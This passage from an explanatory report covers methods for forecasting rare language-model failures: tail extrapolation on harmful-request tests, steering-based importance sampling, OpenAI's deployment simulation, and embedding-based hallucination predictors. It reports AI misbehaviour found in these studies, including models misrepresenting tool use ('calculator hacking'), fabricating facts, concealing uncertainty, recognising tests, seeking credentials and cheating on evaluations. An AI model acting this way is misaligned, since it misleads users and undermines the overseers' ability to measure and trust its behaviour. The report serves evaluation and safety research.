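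For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of test prompts have a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of p has gone from −4 to −3, so it has been multiplied by 0.75. Because the line is straight, the logarithm will be multiplied by 0.75 again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Logarithm of p | Highest p to expect | Basis |
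|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 50 | Forecast |
| 1 million | −1.27 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures here. But according to the forecast, a million prompts will include at least one with a failure probability of several per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very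 far off.

A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, sampling 100 to 500 responses per prompt and searching them for a key term. In that experiment, the typical error in the highest p was only a factor of about 1.5.

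Small risks add up over many prompts, as they do over the steps of a long task, so the paper also forecasts the chance of at least one failure. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

None of these experiments measured hallucination, and the highest p is often the wrong thing to forecast when hallucination is the concern. Most chatbots will be asked about some facts the model never learned, and p for those questions may already be close to 1. The method is better suited to rare and serious errors, such as telling a patient to take ten times the correct dose, where a company needs to know whether even one is likely.

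### Measuring rare failures with fewer runs

The forecast needs a good estimate of p for each test prompt, which takes many runs when p is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests 10,000 times on five open models. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful response in a single run that always chose the most probable token, and the share that got at least one harmful response in 10,000 ordinary runs.

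| Model | Single run | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored the same in a single run but differed by ten points after 10,000 runs. A short test can therefore miss both failures and differences between models.

To avoid so many runs, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build a version of the model that fails much more often, sample from that version, and then correct for having done so. To build it, they compare the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference back in while the model generates text. They also blend this altered model with the original, or use it only for the first few tokens, so that the two don't differ too much. The estimate is

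p ≈ average of [P(response)/Q(response)] × h

where P is the probability of the response under the original model, Q is its probability under the altered one, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a particular false answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered model gives it once in 10. In 500 runs, the altered model will give it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, of a failure, so the total is about 0.05. Dividing by 500 runs gives 0.0001, the original model's rate for that answer. Running the original model 500 times would probably have produced no failures.

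On the harmful requests, this method generally matched the results of 10,000 ordinary runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also tested it for hallucination on two models, using 20 leading questions, and it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped less than it did for sycophancy because hallucinations were more common on these questions, so ordinary sampling found them easily. This is direct evidence that the method can work for hallucination, but the test was very small and used only questions designed to provoke a failure.

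The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model through an online service can't normally use it. It also works well only if the altered model makes the same mistakes as the original. A model altered to make things up more often might invent many more citations but confuse two similar drug names no more often than before. A few hundred samples could then miss the drug error.

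Small changes in wording can greatly change p. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 versions. Picking the worst version exaggerates the typical effect, and 10,000 runs are too few to confirm an estimate of 1 in a million. But the 19% is easy to check, and it shows that a model that passes a test with one wording may still fail with another.

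Wording matters for factual questions too. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts in hallucination benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and the medical benchmark Med-HALT, and reported "severe multiplicity" in the results. A customer-service test should therefore include several wordings of each important question and several runs of each wording.

### When forecasts break down

These forecasts depend on the test prompts being representative of the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and did not study any shift between them. They suggest drawing test prompts from past conversations or a small trial with real users, but note that people may use a model in new ways and that attackers may adapt to it.

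Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on an easy version of this problem. They pooled the 7,725 rewritten requests and used a random 30% to forecast the highest failure probability in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but versions of the same request could fall in both groups, so most of the "unseen" prompts closely resembled prompts in the 30%. Forecasting failures on a new subject would be harder.

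The forecast also requires the upper tail to keep the same shape beyond the range of the test. Suppose that 1 prompt in 5,000 concerns a discontinued product, and the model answers half of those prompts falsely. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of them. The ten riskiest prompts in the test would then concern other subjects, and a line through their scores would contain no information about the product. At 10 million prompts a day, the system would give about 1,000 false answers about the product. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a forecast based on ten prompts is sensitive to which ones happen to be in the test.

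Failures may not be independent, even when the prompts are well chosen. Suppose a model's search tool breaks on 1% of days, and 10% of the model's answers are false on those days and none are on other days. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so if failures were independent, a 1,000-prompt test would have a 37% chance of finding none. But if the company runs the whole test on one day, that chance is 99%, because the tool works on 99% of days. Adding more prompts on the same day would not help. The company should spread its tests over time and also test the system with the tool switched off.

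### Can testing prove very high reliability?

Safety engineers worked out the limits of testing long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t hours without a failure. If its failure rate is constant, and we treat every possible rate as equally likely before the test, the chance that it will run for another s hours without a failure is

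t/(t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. Almost the same formula applies to independent prompts. After 1,000 responses without a hallucination, the chance that the next 1,000 will also have none is about 50%. That chance falls to about 9% for the next 10,000 responses and 0.01% for the next 10 million.

Developers usually have some reason to believe that a high failure rate is unlikely, and starting from that belief gives better odds than these. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, the extra confidence then comes from the earlier belief and not from the test, so the developers need good evidence for it.

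They were concerned with systems such as aircraft controls, for which the usual target was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (more than 100,000 years). They also doubted that adding other evidence, such as good development practices or experience with similar products, would be enough to show that complex software met this target.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, since a company can run millions of prompts in parallel. Most uses can also tolerate far more than one failure in a billion responses. A company that did want to demonstrate such a low rate would have trouble grading the responses. It would need about 3 billion responses without a failure, and a grader that wrongly flagged only one good response in a million would still report 3,000 failures. People would have to check each one, and the test would not measure how many failures the grader missed.

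Restricting what a system can output is sometimes better than testing it extensively. Kalai and colleagues' program gives only stored answers, calculator results or "I don't know". A programmer can read the code to confirm that it never invents an answer, and then check that the stored answers are true, without running a billion tests.

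## Can production error rates be estimated before release?

A company that already runs a popular chatbot has millions of realistic test prompts in its logs. In deployment simulation, the developer gives an unreleased model parts of past conversations, measures how often its new responses fail, and uses that rate to forecast the failure rate after release. OpenAI published the method in June 2026, but its experiments did not measure factual errors in general.

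### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Generate the next response with the unreleased model, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody has recorded before.
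4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of failure, old or new, and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer asked the old model about refunds, got an answer and then asked whether the policy covers sale items. The simulation keeps all three messages, and the new model answers the last one. The simulation stops there because nobody knows what the customer would have said next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

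The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 categories of failure. Eleven covered prohibited content, such as harassment, and most of the rest covered deception or other misconduct.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

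The conversations do not represent all use of OpenAI's models. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, requests from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. A company that builds its own product on one of these models can't assume its customers will see the same rates.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

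Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that caused failures in the past. That test covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons between consecutive models. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%).

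Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content. The test found no failures of this kind in any of the models, so it could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the usual test 7 times out of 10, a much smaller difference. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16.

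The simulation also forecasts the rates. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

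The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because even a crude forecast will correlate well when some failures are over 100 times as common as others and those differences tend to persist from one model to the next. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

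The team's own test also found no overall gain over that assumption. It scored each forecast with

loss = −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

where f is the forecast rate and q is the rate observed after release. The loss is lowest when f equals q. The simulation had a lower loss than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

This average depends heavily on the most common failures. The forecast for "fabricated facts" was too low by a factor of 2.5, which worsened the simulation's average, relative to the previous rate, more than a 21-fold error in a rarer category did. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The team first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better until they corrected it.

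The simulation helped most when behaviour changed. It was a more accurate estimate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, but could start with the previous rate and investigate wherever the simulation differs sharply from it.

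### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. A user may then wrongly believe that the model looked something up. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 per 100,000 responses to 1.7, but it more than tripled to 35.2.

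The same behaviour is also the best evidence that a simulation can reveal new failures. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found it when they later audited a simulated release of that model. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before release. The old model's conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it when answering the same users.

That is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred at a rate above 0.003%. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and very rarely fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses anything that appears at least ten times, and one successful detection is weak support for that assumption.

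### Was it the prompts or the simulation?

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts change after release or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from when GPT-5.2 was in use and one from when GPT-5.4 was. The second set has prompts from the period being forecast, so any difference between the simulated error rate on that set and the real rate must come from the simulation, while the difference between the two simulated rates must come from the change in prompts.

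For example, suppose a new model's real failure rate is 20 per 100,000.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated rate on the new model's conversations | 10 | 10 |
| Simulated rate on the old model's conversations | 5 | 20 |
| Error from the simulated conditions | 2× too low | 2× too low |
| Error from the change in prompts | 2× too low | 2× too high |
| Total error | 4× too low | None |

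In case B, the forecast is correct only because two mistakes cancel out. A developer that checked only the final figure would trust a faulty simulation, and the next forecast might be far off.

The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from flaws in the simulated conditions. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated responses with different software from the software ChatGPT runs on, which they say they have since fixed. Until new forecasts confirm the improvement, errors as large as 21-fold remain possible.

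Prompts also change while a model is in use. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week for a single model than between consecutive models, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks sampling only the most recent ones might work better.

Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send messages, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the very harm that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to make up the results that the tools would have returned. This second model can see:

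- the original conversation
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool requests and results
- some network services, in read-only form

The team tested the method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. They showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated tool results, so a stronger or less similar judge might have noticed more differences.

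### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises it is being tested may not behave as it would in use. OpenAI reports that this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Deployment simulation should reduce the problem because its prompts come from real users.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways on conversations with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

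| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Stating that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The simulated conversations were much closer to real use. The classifier marked 5.1% of them as tests, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

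The figures near 100% show that traditional tests contain obvious clues that they are tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". They do not show that GPT-5.2 noticed the clues while it was working or changed its answers because of them. The tests in this comparison included competition mathematics and standard programming benchmarks. OpenAI says many of its usual safety tests use prompts from real conversations and do not have this problem. The same probably applies to its tests on conversations that users flagged for factual errors.

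Evaluation awareness could still distort a hallucination rate. A model that detects that it is being tested might check its work more carefully, or guess more often because tests usually reward guessing. These experiments did not measure either effect.

### The simulation for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. An automatic monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

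| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a severe flag | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with a milder flag | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The fall in severe flags is too large to be due to chance. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty also became less common, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI published these forecasts on the day it released Astra, before it could check them against real use by customers. OpenAI also warns that the forecasts are a better guide to risk inside the company than to risk for customers, who use the model differently.

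The last row of the table is a concern because Astra's rate of evaluation awareness in the simulation was almost 13 times the 0.76% rate in the original conversations, which came from several models. Some of this difference may reflect Astra itself and not the simulation. When a judge had to pick the real task from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, which OpenAI considers a better guide to how realistic the simulation was. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

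That check can't rule out that a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this may not reflect a drop in awareness itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

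### What does this show about hallucination?

None of the 20 categories in the original study specifically covers factual errors, but four come close. The table gives their rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | What it counts | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
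| Conceals uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claiming to have done or owned something in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

The "fabricated facts" category covers only a small part of hallucination, despite its name. If a model gives the wrong birthday and its reasoning shows no doubt, the response does not count as a fabricated fact. GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was about 0.27%. On prompts meant to resemble real conversations, about 5.8% of its responses contained a major factual error, more than 20 times that rate. The two tests used different prompts and graders, but most factual errors clearly fall outside the category.

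The results in these four categories are mixed. The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which anyone relying on the previous model's rate would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but they rose by a fifth. If forecasts for ordinary factual errors were equally uneven, a company could not rely on any single one.

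A developer could adapt the method to measure hallucination by changing the grader. OpenAI says deployment simulation could measure any property of a model in use. The sample could be far smaller, perhaps a few thousand responses, because factual errors are more common than most of the failures in the study.

A model's reasoning won't reveal a mistake the model does not detect, so the new grader would need outside sources. Checking the forecast after release with the same grader would not expose any bias in the grader, because the predicted and measured error rates would be wrong in the same way.

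Web search is also hard to simulate because its results change over time. If a user asked on Monday who won the previous night's match, a simulation three weeks later will find different pages. The model might find the right answer more easily, or give the result of a more recent match. The developer could save the original search results, but a new model may run different searches. Search can halve the rate of major errors, so simulating it poorly could make the forecast very inaccurate.

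The old model's mistakes may also affect the result. Suppose it invented a refund policy early in a conversation, and the user's next message asks how to apply for the refund. The new model might repeat the error, even though it would never have invented the policy itself. The simulation would then overstate the new model's error rate. To measure this effect, the developer could compare error rates on first messages, which follow no earlier answer, with those on later ones.

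Leaving out conversations with attachments matters more for hallucination than for most of the failures in the study. Many users attach the document they want summarised, so a forecast from the remaining conversations could miss most errors in summaries.

### Rare failures and new uses

A simulation can reveal only failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 50 times a day in a system that receives 10 million prompts a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

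The severity scale in the Astra simulation had a higher level for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. Neither model received a flag at that level in 54,218 tasks, but by the rule of three, this shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 18,000. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. OpenAI still uses adversarial tests and attempts by experts to make the model misbehave, because these can find severe failures that ordinary conversations would almost never trigger.

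Simulating more conversations would not help with a use that did not exist when the old model was in service. For example, before OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, it had no customer conversations with them to replay. It could test dots on similar tasks from its coding agents, but customers might give them quite different work. The study covered consecutive models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating its results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

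A small trial release could help a developer estimate production error rates. The developer could give the new product to a few thousand users and grade their conversations before opening it to everyone. The estimate would be less accurate if the first users differed from later ones, as early customers for new technology often do.

### Who has the conversations?

The best data for these forecasts is private. An outside auditor can't replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, and OpenAI can't replay its competitors' conversations. To see whether public data would work instead, the team used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

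The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This makes the method useful but not very reliable for choosing between two similar models.

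*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined the public version in more detail with five models. About 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The public version also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

WildChat-based estimates were much less accurate in six categories that the paper treats as most relevant to agents, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this, since the average error across all kinds of misbehaviour was only a factor of 3.6. Even so, the estimates were least accurate in the categories closest to hallucination. WildChat conversations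 are also mostly short. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor who checked factual claims against outside sources would depend less on the reasoning, because they could identify a wrong date without it.

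Public conversations let an auditor compare models from different companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag responses as misaligned. A ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, was available for 11 of the models and almost matched theirs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary failures, including hallucination, rather than the severe misconduct that Petri aims to find. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models.

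A company that builds a product on someone else's model is in a better position than an auditor to estimate production error rates, because it has its own customers' conversations. If its privacy terms allow, it can replay a random sample of them with a new model before switching. It should first replay the sample with the current model and compare the resulting error rate with the one in production. If the production rate is 6% and the replay gives 3%, the replay is missing something, perhaps a document that the live system looks up, and the company should fix that before it trusts a forecast for the new model.

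## Can prompts likely to cause hallucination be recognised before the model answers?

Measuring a prompt's failure probability takes many runs, and a company can't run a prompt that nobody has sent yet. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate the risk from the prompt, before the model generates anything. A reliable estimate would let a company rank unseen prompts and send the riskiest ones to a web search or a person. Broadwater and Broadwater's classifier similarly estimated the risk of unsafe responses, to choose prompts for repeated testing.

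### Turning a prompt into numbers

Many of these methods start with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text. Developers train an embedding model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, turns a text into 1,536 numbers, which act as coordinates in a space. In that space, "What is the capital of France?" is close to "Which city is France's capital?" and far from a request to fix a computer program.

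Cosine distance is a common measure of how far apart two texts are. It equals 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the texts' lists of numbers when each list is drawn as an arrow from the origin. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Closeness between prompts reflects their subject and wording, not whether a model can answer them correctly. Questions about two people's birthdays are close together even if one birthday appears thousands of times in the training data and the other only once.

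A small change in a prompt can also affect the answer more than it affects the prompt's embedding. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found cases where an open model answered the same factual question correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. Two such prompts would have similar embeddings, and so probably similar risk scores.

### A warning system based on position

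Cassim, Yun and Perez, in *When the Manifold Bends, the Model Lies*, a 2025 project for a Harvard course, tested whether a prompt's position among other prompts predicts hallucination. They used templates to generate 449 prompts in five categories:

| Category | Prompts | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 98 | "What is the capital of France?" |
| Nonexistent | 120 | "Who is the CEO of FizzCorp?" |
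| Impossible | 30 | "What is the exact decimal expansion of π?" |
| Ambiguous | 120 | "What is the best color?" |
| Borderline | 81 | Obscure facts and questions whose answer depends on the date |

Ten models answered every prompt, and three of those models labelled the responses by majority vote. They labelled 309 of the 4,490 responses (6.9%) as hallucinations. The rate ranged from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

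Cassim and colleagues then calculated four features of each prompt's embedding, x:

| Feature | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | ‖x − μ‖ | The prompt is far from the average prompt, μ |
| Curvature | 1 − (λ₁ + … + λₘ) | The 30 nearest prompts do not lie close to a flat surface |
| Density | Average cosine distance to the 10 nearest prompts | Few prompts are similar |
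| Local dimension | Based on r₂/r₁; in its simplest form, 1/ln(r₂/r₁) | Nearby prompts spread out in many directions |

Each λ is the share of the variation among the 30 neighbours that lies along one of their m main directions. The distances r₁ and r₂ are those to the nearest and second-nearest prompts. The names "centrality" and "density" are misleading, because a prompt with high centrality is far from the centre and one with high density has few close neighbours.

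The warning system uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Cassim and colleagues report how it performs when it flags the riskiest 30%, 40% or 50%:

| Share flagged | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88.7% | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| 40% | 93.5% | 13.2% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

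Recall is the share of hallucinations that the system flags. Precision is the share of flags that are hallucinations. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the system flags. These figures imply that about 56 of every 1,000 responses in the test were hallucinations. The system would flag 300 of the 1,000, catching 50 hallucinations, missing 6 and raising 250 false alarms.

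Precision depends on how common hallucinations are. With b for the overall hallucination rate,

precision = recall × b / [recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)]

If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the first row's precision would be 46% for a system that hallucinates 20% of the time, but only about 3% for one that hallucinates 1% of the time. A company would therefore have to handle more false alarms for each hallucination caught if its model hallucinated less often.

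Cassim and colleagues also write that flagging 30% of prompts "prevents" about 89% of hallucinations, but prevention depends on how the company responds to the flags. If it responded to each one with a web search that halved the error rate, it would prevent about 44% of them.

### Does the system recognise risk or the type of question?

Researchers often summarise a risk score with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The curve in the name plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

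A classifier given only each prompt's category had an AUC of 0.955. Adding the geometric features raised it to 0.971, a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.012), so most of the accuracy came from the category.

The category results explain why. Cassim and colleagues report hallucination rates of 85.8% for nonexistent subjects and 33.3% for impossible questions. If the factual and ambiguous prompts never caused a hallucination, predicting from category alone would give an AUC of 0.96. A rule that flagged every question about an invented company would do well in this test, but it could not identify the real companies a model knows too little about.

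The warning system's own AUC, estimated from its three published thresholds, is about 0.82, not 0.971. A rate of 85.8% across the 1,200 responses to nonexistent-subject prompts would mean about 1,030 hallucinations, but the ten models produced only 309 in total. The analysis that gave the 0.971 may have counted a prompt as a failure if any of the models hallucinated.

Ranking prompts within one category is a better test of geometry. On this test, a classifier had an AUC of 0.929 for the nonexistent-subject prompts and 0.5 for the impossible ones, although the paper's discussion section reports 0.929 for the impossible prompts.

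Even the 0.929 might come from recognising templates. "Explain the Law of Digital Convergence in engineering" drew hallucinations from nine of the ten models, and "Explain the Principle of Temporal Efficiency in engineering" drew them from eight. Both the law and the principle are invented, and the prompts are so alike that their embeddings are probably close together. A classifier trained on one can recognise the other by that similarity, without measuring the models' knowledge.

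### Did the test use new prompts?

Cassim and colleagues don't say whether they tested the thresholds on data that they hadn't used to fit the weights. They probably did hold some data back, because their percentages fit a test set of 1,104 responses in which the system flagged 55 of 62 hallucinations, and 1,104 is exactly 30% of the 3,680 responses in their main analysis.

But each prompt had ten responses, and 1,104 is not a multiple of ten, which suggests that the data was split by response rather than by prompt. All ten responses to a prompt had the same four feature values. If a random 30% of responses went into the test set, almost every prompt in it would also have been in the training data. A regression with only four features can't memorise hundreds of prompts, so this overlap may not have raised the score by much. Still, the result does not show how the system would perform on new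 prompts.

The 3,680 responses correspond to 368 prompts, 81 fewer than the full set. The full set has 81 borderline prompts, so the analysis probably left them out. If so, it excluded the prompts about obscure real facts, which most resemble the hard cases in ordinary use.

Treating the responses as independent also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If one model hallucinates on a prompt, the others are more likely to, and the average correlation between models' errors was 0.319. With ten responses per prompt, a standard correction multiplies the variance by

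1 + 9 × 0.319 ≈ 3.9

This roughly doubles the standard errors. The p-values for centrality and curvature would rise from about 0.001 or less to about 0.09 and 0.06, so neither would be significant at the usual 5% level.

The correlations between the features and hallucination are weak, and they change with the embedding model:

| Embedding model | Centrality | Curvature | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
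| text-embedding-3-small | −0.116 | −0.005 | 0.091 |
| text-embedding-3-large | −0.046 | −0.035 | 0.011 |
| all-mpnet-v2 | −0.111 | 0.006 | −0.003 |

A correlation of −0.116 means that centrality accounts for about 1.3% of the variation in whether a response is a hallucination. The negative sign means that prompts far from the centre caused fewer hallucinations, but Cassim and colleagues conclude that outlying prompts are riskier. The 120 nonexistent-subject prompts may have pulled the centre towards themselves, in which case closeness to the centre would partly measure how much a prompt resembles a question about something invented.

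The labels are also uncertain. The paper reports that a human checker agreed with the panel on 90% of 50 responses, but gives the count as 40 of 50, which is 80%. At a hallucination rate of 6.9%, a random sample of 50 would contain only about three or four hallucinations, so even 90% agreement would be weak evidence of how well the panel identifies them. The panel also labelled Australia's Sapphire Coast as fictional, an error that Cassim and colleagues found and removed.

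The features describe a prompt's position relative to these 449 prompts, and a real customer's question might be far from all of them. A cut-off that flags 30% of the test prompts could therefore flag 5% or 80% of prompts in production.

### What happens with new kinds of question?

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the embeddings of general trivia questions to predict whether each of six open models would answer correctly. The classifiers ranked familiar trivia well but did much worse on all three new sets of questions, which covered the country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event.

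The same study tested a second method that uses the chatbot's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Because hidden states come from the chatbot itself, they may contain information about what that particular model knows, whereas an embedding from a separate company's model is the same whichever chatbot will answer.

The method averages the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly, does the same for those it got wrong, and draws a line between the two averages. With c for the average on correct answers, e for the average on errors and h for the hidden state of a new question, the score is

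(h − m) · (c − e) / ‖c − e‖

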